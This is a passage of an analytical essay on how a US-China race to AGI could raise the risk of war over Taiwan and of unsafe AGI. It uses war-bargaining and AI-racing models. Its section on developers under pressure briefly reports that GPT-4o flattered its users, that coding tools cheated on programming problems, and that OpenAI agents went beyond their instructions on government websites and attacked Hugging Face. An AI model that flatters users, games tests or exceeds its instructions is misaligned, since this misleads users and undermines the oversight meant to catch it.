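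Ord (2020) faced the same problem in *The Precipice* when trying to add up existential risks, which he defines as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. He thinks we should expect "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", a line that the reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quote from the book. Since nobody can measure these correlations well, he recommends checking how much the answer changes if the risks are assumed to be independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated. This check gives the following results for the invented chances of 0.15 and 0.20.

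| Assumption | Both | Exactly one | Neither | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully anti-correlated | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Independent | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Tense-or-mild race | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Fully correlated | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Assuming independence gives a tolerable first estimate of the chance of at least one disaster, since the true figure can't be more than 3 percentage points higher or 12 points lower. The assumption is much less useful for estimating the chance of both, because the true figure could be as low as zero or as high as five times the estimate.

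Ord mostly needs the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because destroying humanity's potential a second time would add nothing. If the probability of each risk is held fixed, positive correlation slightly lowers that chance. But most people would probably survive a Taiwan war and then have to live with whatever AGI came next, so both disasters together could be much worse than either alone. Positive correlation makes that combination more likely, so here it may be bad overall, depending on how much worse the combination is.

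The same arithmetic affects the many-risks argument in *Against racing to AGI*, which lists preventive war (a war begun because a state expects to be weaker later) among several independent ways AGI development could end in catastrophe. It argues that the more such risks there are, the higher the chance that at least one of them happens. That is right, but the argument is strongest if the risks are anti-correlated and weakest if they tend to occur together, so claiming that they are tightly correlated weakens it.

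In an experiment by Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, participants divided a fixed budget among several independent existential risks and spread the money too evenly. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while doubling the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%. Elga accepts that the advantage of focusing on the greater risk is modest when survival is likely. If the independent risks are 15% for war and 20% for an AGI disaster, cutting the AGI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding both by 0.85 points, only about 6% more than the 0.8 points gained by cutting the war risk by the same amount.

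Stories about double disasters also warrant some suspicion in general. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord pointed out that two independent events with a one in a hundred chance each will both happen only one time in ten thousand. Such combinations therefore add little to the total risk unless the events are correlated, though Ord added that few people had tried to build the scariest cases. His point has less force for a Taiwan war and unsafe AGI if their probabilities are anywhere near the invented 15% and 20%, which would give a 3% chance of both even without correlation.

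### Great-power war as a risk factor

A war over Taiwan would probably not end humanity's prospects by itself, but it could raise the chance that something else does. Ord calls this an existential risk factor. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines the term as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that decreases it. Brian Tse (2018) had already argued in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* that war between great powers makes both nuclear weapon use and the development of unsafe technology more likely.

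Ord measures a risk factor by estimating how much existential risk would disappear without it. He told Wiblin and colleagues that guaranteeing no great-power war for a century would remove something like a tenth of the total. Since he put the total risk at one in six, great-power war accounts for about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points, which is far more than asteroids. The contributions of different risk factors don't add up to the total because the factors overlap, so removing one reduces how much risk removing the next would eliminate.

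The estimate is a rough judgement, and it doesn't transfer easily to Taiwan. It covers a century, every kind of existential catastrophe and every possible great-power war, whereas a war between China and Taiwan alone might not count as a great-power war. It is also unclear what the button removes. Ord attributed the reduction to countries cooperating more and building fewer weapons, which both follow from removing the fear of war as well as the fighting.

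That ambiguity makes a large difference in the tense-or-mild model. A button that prevented only the war would leave the chance of unsafe AGI at 20%, because war doesn't affect AGI in the model. War would then not be a risk factor for unsafe AGI, despite the correlation. A button that guaranteed a mild race would cut the chance of unsafe AGI to 10% and the chance of war to 5%. In the version where a war halves the AGI danger, preventing the war would raise the chance of unsafe AGI from 18% to 20%, so the war would be a security factor with respect to AGI.

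In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, Stephen Clare treats tension itself as the risk factor. He imagines a "tension metre" for relations between the great powers, and thinks that learning it would read high would be reason to worry quite a lot more about the coming decades, even if no war followed. Tension could speed up the development of dangerous technologies, lead countries to neglect safety in order to develop them faster, and make it harder to cooperate on anything else. A war could cause a catastrophe directly, or reshape international institutions and the balance of power for a long time.

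Most of Clare's evidence comes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the number of nuclear warheads in the world grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after it signed the 1972 treaty banning them, and accidental releases from its facilities killed dozens of people. More recently, in 2022, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at what it saw as American provocation over Taiwan. That dispute had nothing to do with climate policy, and talks on AI safety could also break down over an unrelated dispute.

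These cases show that tension can do damage without a war, but not how much damage to expect, and some of its effects are helpful. The Cuban missile crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders into setting up a direct line so that they could communicate faster in the next crisis. Rivals who fear each other may also invest more in defences, and countries that refuse to copy one another's policies are less likely to all make the same mistake. Clare is probably right that the harmful effects are larger, at least for a technology in which caution takes time, but nobody has measured the net effect.

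In the tense-or-mild model, something like a coin toss fixes the tension before anything else happens, but Clare thinks AI competition both results from tension and adds to it. Countries that expect powerful AI to give them an advantage have an apparent incentive to race, racing makes relations worse, and worse relations make it harder to reduce the danger together. A government that decides to race may therefore help create the tension that makes both a war and unsafe AGI more likely.

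## How a race to AGI could lead to war over Taiwan

A government that sees its rival about to pull ahead might decide to fight while it still can. This is the most direct way in which a race to AGI could cause a war. Applied to Taiwan, with China as the side that is behind, the argument has four premises:

1. China's leaders believe that AGI will give whoever has it decisive power over other states.
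2. They expect the United States to get it first and to leave China in a much worse position.
3. They can't trust American promises about how the United States would behave after that.
4. An attack on Taiwan, or a blockade, could change the outcome at a cost China can bear.

If all four premises hold, Chinese leaders would rather fight now than wait, which would lead to a preventive war. (A pre-emptive war is one that a state starts because it expects an attack at any moment, though writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably.) The premises are demanding, and the argument in this form fails if any of them is false. But leaders who only half believe them might still take bigger risks in a crisis that began over something else.

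### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should prefer to agree on something like that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

One is that leaders know things about their own strength that they can't credibly share. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than Russia realised, but it couldn't prove this without revealing how it planned to win. Military AI may create the same difficulty, because demonstrating a cyber weapon shows a rival which weaknesses to repair.

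The other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other. It arises when one state is rising and the other is declining. The rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength, because that might avert an attack now. But once it is stronger it will want better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. In Fearon's account, the declining state foresees this and attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's answers to the run-up to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

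Fearon's model gives an exact condition. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c the cost of war to the declining state, and δ the value of next year's benefits compared with this year's, between 0 and 1. Attacking now is rational for the declining state if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Fearon counts the cost of war as a single loss, so a state that cares enough about the future would fight over quite a small shift in power. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead lets war permanently destroy a fraction d of whatever the two sides are fighting over. If both care about the distant future almost as much as about the present, the declining state attacks when:

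Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. In words, the gain from fighting now instead of later has to exceed what the fighting destroys.

In an invented example, the United States and China are dividing something worth 100 a year, such as influence over Taiwan and the seas around it. China has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance once the United States has AGI. A war would destroy a fifth of the value, leaving 80 a year for the winner. China would therefore get 48 a year on average (60% of 80) by fighting now. After AGI, the United States could get 64 a year on average (80% of 80) by fighting, so it wouldn't accept less than that in peace. That would leave China with at most 36 a year, so China does better in the long run by attacking before the United States has AGI.

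Yet both sides would prefer to split the 100 equally for ever. China would get 50 instead of 48, and the United States would get 50 instead of the 32 it could expect from a war today. The deal fails because the United States could demand 64 as soon as it had AGI. If China's chance of winning fell only to 40%, China could keep up to 52 a year in peace and would not attack.

Powell's condition gives the following thresholds.

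| Share of the value that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that makes war rational |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 30% | More than 43 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% or more | No fall is large enough |

The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size, because a shift that would cause a war if it came suddenly might not cause one if it came gradually. Suppose both sides value each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's. Fighting now is then worth 480 to China in total. If the whole 40-point fall comes next year, waiting is worth at most 424, even if the United States concedes everything in the meantime. If the fall comes in four yearly steps of 10 points, the United States can concede everything for four years instead of one, and waiting could be worth as much as 580.

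The model leaves out a lot. It treats each country as a single person with fixed aims and assumes that war settles a dispute permanently, though a war over Taiwan might not. It is most useful for identifying what to ask about AGI: how large a shift leaders expect, how quickly they expect it, and how much they think a war would destroy.

### Applying the model to AGI

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply that China could have a reason to attack. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China's government would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might then judge that a limited cyber or conventional attack on American data centres or chip factories was less dangerous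 than letting the United States finish.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then nobody needs to race them. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. Or rivals might think they could win, but only if the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. The United States gains no lasting lead if China can steal the results, but security that prevents theft gives China more reason to attack.

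This argument works well against someone who is confident of both assumptions. Many supporters of racing believe something weaker, such as that AI will bring large advantages short of total dominance. On that view, the expected shift in power is smaller and slower, so the motive for war is weaker. Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to superintelligence partly because a state might benefit from AGI only gradually, by spreading it through its economy, and other states could keep up.

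Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are less alarmed, finding that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They have since revised the paper for the research organisation RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which they think the danger depends:

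- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how effective the various ways of preventing it would be
- how much those would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

They conclude that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. This is close to what Powell's condition implies, except that leaders must also think force would work.

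Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This counts against the Taiwan argument, in which the state without AGI strikes first, but it makes sense. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it to attack with few losses, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the more dangerous moment could come after an American success, when Washington has to decide whether to let China catch up. An American strike on Chinese data centres could easily lead to a war over Taiwan, because China has the most to gain there and American forces are within easy range.

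Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also doubt that either country would deliberately start a war over AI. They find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival for doing something ostensibly harmless, although that would change if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, improving itself faster and faster. They make the more modest argument that an AI race would add to the existing tension over Taiwan, making a crisis in the strait more likely to become a war.

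A race to AGI could lead to war over Taiwan even if nobody chooses a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and historians have often treated the war as preventive. Fearon thinks this fear did not cause the war by itself, because Berlin seems to have hoped Russia would back down, but it made German leaders much more willing to risk war. An AI race could likewise make leaders more willing to risk war in a dispute over an arms sale or a collision at sea.

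### Whether leaders will believe in AGI

Leaders won't go to war over AGI if they don't believe in it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence of it. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will scale up to superintelligence. In the example above, where war destroys a fifth of the value, Chinese leaders would need to be more than about 63% sure of the 40-point fall for an attack to make sense, because 63% of 40 is just over the 25-point threshold.

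That protection may not last. IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely and to have the spies and analysts to do it well. American advocates also state their hopes for AI publicly. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". If Chinese leaders changed their minds late in the race, they would have little time to negotiate.

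Clark points out that explaining to leaders how much AGI could change may be good policy in most respects, but it also gives them a reason to attack. Yet Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence are also likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of it. On this one point, reducing one risk can increase the other.

### Nuclear weapons and what China could lose

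Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm China, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. A perfect missile defence would be harder still, and China could get round it with decoys, unpredictable flight paths or bombs smuggled in by sea. The United States can't safely invade North Korea, despite having a vastly larger economy and arsenal, and a lead in AGI would not let it overrun China either, so Beijing would have no need to panic.

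This is a strong reply to the claim that AGI threatens China's survival, but a weaker one to the claim that it threatens China's hopes of taking Taiwan. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize or hold territory that is not vital to a nuclear opponent, and guesses that it would favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. If so, an invasion might become permanently impossible once the United States and Taiwan had AGI. Chinese leaders who were determined to take the island could then see a last chance to invade before that happened, even if they had no fear for China's survival.

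Nuclear weapons also make such a war much more destructive, and in Powell's model no shift in power justifies a war that destroys half of what is at stake. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk tends to win. He names Taiwan as one of the places where the risk of nuclear war can't be eliminated. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Even if a first strike were impossible, war could break out if Beijing thought Washington would soon be capable of one.

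### Whether the United States could make a promise China believes

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. By "restraint" they mean not using AI in this way, rather than developing it more slowly. They identify two obstacles. First, how the United States behaves today may reveal little about how it would behave with far more power, and penalties that look severe now may look trivial then. Second, American intentions could change, because new people take office and because power may change the people who have it.

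Public promises are weak. A US president who broke a promise to China would lose some reputation abroad, but American voters might not punish the president if the United States seemed to gain from it. An aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had AGI. Patell and Guest think that measures that make aggression difficult or impossible would be more convincing than measures that only make it embarrassing, but the most effective measures depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

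They are more hopeful about realistic cases. China would not be certain that AGI can bring decisive power, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to crush China. A promise then only has to reassure China enough that war does not look worthwhile. If China expects to catch up, the promise might not have to last forever. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning, so a government can accept this kind of limit in its own interest.

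Private companies complicate any such promise. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Washington's promise would have to cover what companies build, or Beijing would at least have to believe that it did.

An agreement not to build superintelligence would avoid the need to trust anyone who had it. Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible because the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This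 conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If states thought winning the race was worth 12, each would race whatever the other did, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or the collapse of its own democracy.

### Whether a faster race would be more stable

Sarah Kreps, the first contributor to the collection, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how close their rivals are. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the dangerous period before AGI if governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing in use. AGI might then help them avoid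 misunderstandings, for example by modelling how a rival would interpret a blockade.

Kreps may be right about wars that start from misjudgement, but the commitment problem doesn't depend on misjudgement. A clear view of an American breakthrough might make China's leaders more anxious to act. Speed is also one of the things that make a power shift dangerous in Powell's model. The proposal would work best if AGI came too quickly for China to prepare an attack, which is a gamble because a blockade would take less preparation than an invasion. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, less of the uncertain period is left to shorten.

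### Why Taiwan would be the target

Much of this would apply to any two nuclear rivals. Taiwan matters because American AI depends on its chips and packaging, so China could try to stall an American project without attacking the United States. Blowing up a data centre in Virginia would almost certainly mean war with America, but a blockade of Taiwan might not.

It is less clear how much an attack would achieve. Data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. If AGI were a year away, the United States might already own the hardware it needed, and if AGI were fifteen years away, factories elsewhere could have taken over. An attack would do most to stop American AGI if AGI were due somewhere between those dates. If Beijing thought an attack would cut the chance of a decisive American lead from 40% to 30%, attacking purely to prevent that lead would be worthwhile only if American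 dominance were more than ten times as bad for China as the war. China also has options that would harm it less than a war, including stealing the technology and the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss as a deterrent.

Hsiao's more basic objection is that Beijing wanted to take Taiwan long before the AI race began. Chips are not why China wants the island, but they could affect when it acts. If Chinese leaders already thought taking Taiwan was almost worth a war, a small chance of slowing American AI could persuade them to start one. If they thought it was far from worth a war, that chance would make no difference. Which of these is closer to their actual view matters more than anything about AI, and outsiders don't know.

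Many people in Taiwan have hoped that chips would protect them, an idea known as the "silicon shield". China would hesitate to destroy factories that its own economy needs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend them. For now, the AI race strengthens the American reason to defend Taiwan, but it weakens China's reason to hold back. Hsiao notes that China is planning to do without TSMC. That gives Beijing less reason to seize the factories, which probably wouldn't work after an invasion anyway, but China would also lose less if they shut down.

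Once new factories in Arizona let the United States make and package enough advanced chips at home, an attack on Taiwan will do less to slow American AI, but Washington will also have less reason to fight for the island. A Chinese leader who wanted to slow American AI by moving against Taiwan would have to act before then, while one who mainly wanted Taiwan itself might do better to wait.

There are two objections to the United States trying to remove the danger by letting China have Taiwan. The first is that the island belongs to the people who live there. The second is strategic. Powell's work suggests that when territory is itself a source of military power, giving it up strengthens the other side and invites further demands. Small concessions need not lead to war, because each one changes the balance only slightly. But a chip industry can't be handed over gradually, and if the factories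 survived, China would gain control of most of the world's advanced chips at once.

### Export controls and chip sales

American export controls could make war more likely in two ways. By holding back Chinese AI, they make China's leaders expect a larger fall in power (the Δ in Powell's condition). They also reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped, because China already can't buy the restricted chips.

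The second effect is easy to exaggerate. In a war, China would still lose the less advanced chips it buys from Taiwan and much of its foreign trade. Losing the best AI chips would be a small loss by comparison. The first effect seems more important, if Chinese leaders believe in AGI at all. But controls may leave China's armed forces somewhat weaker than they would otherwise be, making an attack less attractive.

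Selling chips to China would reverse these effects. Fearon observes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit or give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. European powers did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals take compensation elsewhere. In the earlier example, if chip sales meant that China's chance of winning fell by 20 points instead of 40, China would no longer have a reason to attack.

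How much a sale reassured China would depend on its form. China could keep using chips already in its data centres until they became obsolete, without having to trust anyone's promises. A promise to keep selling chips would be less reassuring, because Washington could break it when it mattered most. Renting China computing power in American-owned data centres would reassure it even less. China's proposed limits on having chips made abroad suggest that it may not want to depend on the United States in any case.

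Sales could also make war more likely. They might strengthen the forces that China would use against Taiwan, and if China seemed about to overtake the United States, Washington rather than Beijing would have a motive for preventive war. Even if sales kept the peace, they would do so by narrowing the American lead. That would recreate the third of Katzke and Futerman's conditions, in which China thinks it can win the race and so doesn't attack, but both sides race too closely to spend time making AGI safe.

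## How the same race could make AGI less safe

Making AI safer takes time and computing power that a developer could use to make it more capable. A company with no rivals loses little by testing a new system for three more months, but a company with a rival two months behind could lose first place by running the same tests. It alone would bear that loss, while everyone, including the rival, would benefit from avoiding a disaster. Developers can therefore end up taking less care than all of them would like, even if they agree about the danger. Within a country, the law can require every company to run the same tests. Rendall and colleagues point out that this is much harder between sovereign states.

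### How enmity, rivals and information affect caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety cancels out a unit of capability. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

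A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any capabilities, even its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

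s = μ / (en)

If this exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, where dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
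|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and the best of many teams is seldom weak. Outside the model, extra competitors also make it more likely that one of them sees no danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though few of the 72 were serious contenders.

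The more surprising result is that information makes the race less safe. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so do two teams that know they are almost level. This complicates Kreps's proposal that rivals should be able to follow each other's progress. Test results could keep Beijing from imagining an American breakthrough, but they might also show that China was only one step behind. However, the model covers only information about capability, and evidence that a rival was taking precautions could make the race safer.

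The case in which everyone knows everyone's capability also shows what a lead is worth. Call the leader's advantage over the second team L. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to s − L, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will hold back as long as this is at least as good, so the safest level the leader can afford is:

s = L / e

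With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises that to 60%.

The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, as in "better dead than Red". It also lets a trailing team respond only by taking fewer precautions, not by attacking the leader.

### When two governments would both slow down

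Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams are already racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when a government would choose to race at all. Each of two countries develops AI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to get AGI. The first to do so receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers loss of control, misuse and instability between great powers. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. Its expected payoffs are:

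| This country's choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating pays when:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first. When it exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did.

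With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the left side is 2.4. If c is 1, each country gets 6 when both hold back and 5 when both accelerate. But a country that accelerates alone gets 7.4, so neither can rely on the other to hold back. If c is 4, accelerating alone brings only 4.4, so neither has a reason to accelerate if the other holds back. Both could still end up racing, because each gets 2 when both accelerate, and a country that slowed down alone would get −0.4. A greater danger therefore makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since each government also has to expect the other to hold back.

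This result assumes that a second racing country adds no danger beyond what the first has already created, which is doubtful. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the things future work could change. In the example, if joining a race added more than 2.4 to the shared cost, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was already racing. Two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one, so the model may overstate the case for matching a rival's pace.

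Governments can also revise their choices as they go. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version with repeated rounds, in each of which AGI arrives with some probability, here called q. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when:

[q / (1 − q)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. C is what a country earns from AI in each round before AGI if both countries hold back, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With c at 1, C has to exceed F by only 0.16 for restraint to last if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a round, but by 1.4 if the chance is 50%.

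Restraint becomes easier to sustain if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. If income before AGI is the same at either pace, restraint holds when c > q(0.5 − x)(A − B). In the example where c = 1, which was a prisoner's dilemma when played once, restraint now holds if q is below about 42%. In practice, q is the chance that AGI arrives before the other side can notice the cheating and respond, so quick detection matters a great deal.

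Both versions assume the two governments see the same costs and benefits. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump believes fears about AI are overblown. A government that underestimates c will act as though it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the real danger makes restraint worthwhile.

### Whether faster AI also speeds up safety research

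Supporters of racing reply that slowing AI down might slow safety work by about as much, because safety researchers need powerful models to study, and those models can do some of the research themselves.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this in *Against racing to AGI*, but argue that a race still means less safety work gets done before AI reaches each level of capability. If a race makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers get half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. The race might make up for the lost time by attracting enough money and AI labour to double the safety work done each month, but they expect competition to pull people and AI systems towards building more capable models instead.

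They also think a race makes safety research less useful. They borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the developer can handle more capability than it has built. Tests for deception or dangerous skills can show that a model is about to exceed that limit, but the warning does little good if competition prevents the developer from stopping. This seems to be their best argument, because much current safety research consists of such tests, and more powerful models won't by themselves make a company willing to act on the results.

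Other precautions are political rather than technical. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and rival governments need time to negotiate. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the risks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the case for racing in a table of payoffs, then revise the numbers. At first, each country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. They cut the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because coming first may not bring lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

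That is true only in the strict sense. On the revised numbers, if the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing never does worse and sometimes does better. The conclusion rests on two further claims, that holding back makes the rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. Both are plausible, but they depend on how Beijing and Washington would react, which the table doesn't show.

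### What developers have done under pressure

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that AI companies were already cutting corners in 2025. They were giving outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that the companies had become better at testing, but if that explained the whole change, he would expect them to have also fixed more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely available coding tools cheated on programming problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

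This is fairly good evidence that competition shortened testing, but weaker evidence about the race with China. These companies were competing mainly with one another and would continue to do so if the two governments ended their rivalry. The race with China affects safety more through what governments require of the companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how politicians and companies use the fear of losing to China to argue against safety rules. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race, but Congress did not enact it.

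Abiri doubts that dropping such rules would make American companies much faster, since some of them report that well-designed governance speeds up their work. But much of the research behind this view is about environmental regulation and may not apply to a rule that requires a company to delay its best model.

In 2026 OpenAI twice delayed its best models. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it carried out smaller tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under a new rule, staff must pause a run if they can't establish within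 30 minutes that an alert about the model's behaviour is false.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the compute overhead of one of these precautions at 20%. The precautions also lost OpenAI ground to Anthropic, its closest rival, which had argued days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down.

OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. It said it expected to have to pause again. It resumed training on 1 October.

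The two pauses show that competition doesn't always stop a leading developer from slowing down. But each lasted two weeks or less, a small part of a lead of several months. Both followed embarrassing incidents, the first a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI start-up Hugging Face, and Condon notes that lawmakers and experts were pressing the companies to slow down. It is unclear whether a company would give up six months because of a danger that had not yet caused harm.

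OpenAI seems to doubt that companies should handle this alone. In 2025, as Abiri recounts, it warned the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". A year later, OpenAI promised in *AI policy window* to advocate for international standards on when development should slow or stop. A company can sincerely hold both views, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would gain from a rule that slowed them equally.

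### Whether a lead can buy safety

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues for racing from the same worry about close races. If the United States led by only two months, it would have to rush from human-level AI to superintelligence, because any delay might let China overtake it. A two-year lead would let it pause for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power from building AI to making it safe. Aschenbrenner has little hope of a treaty while the race is close, since either side could break it in secret and win within months. In his plan, Washington would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

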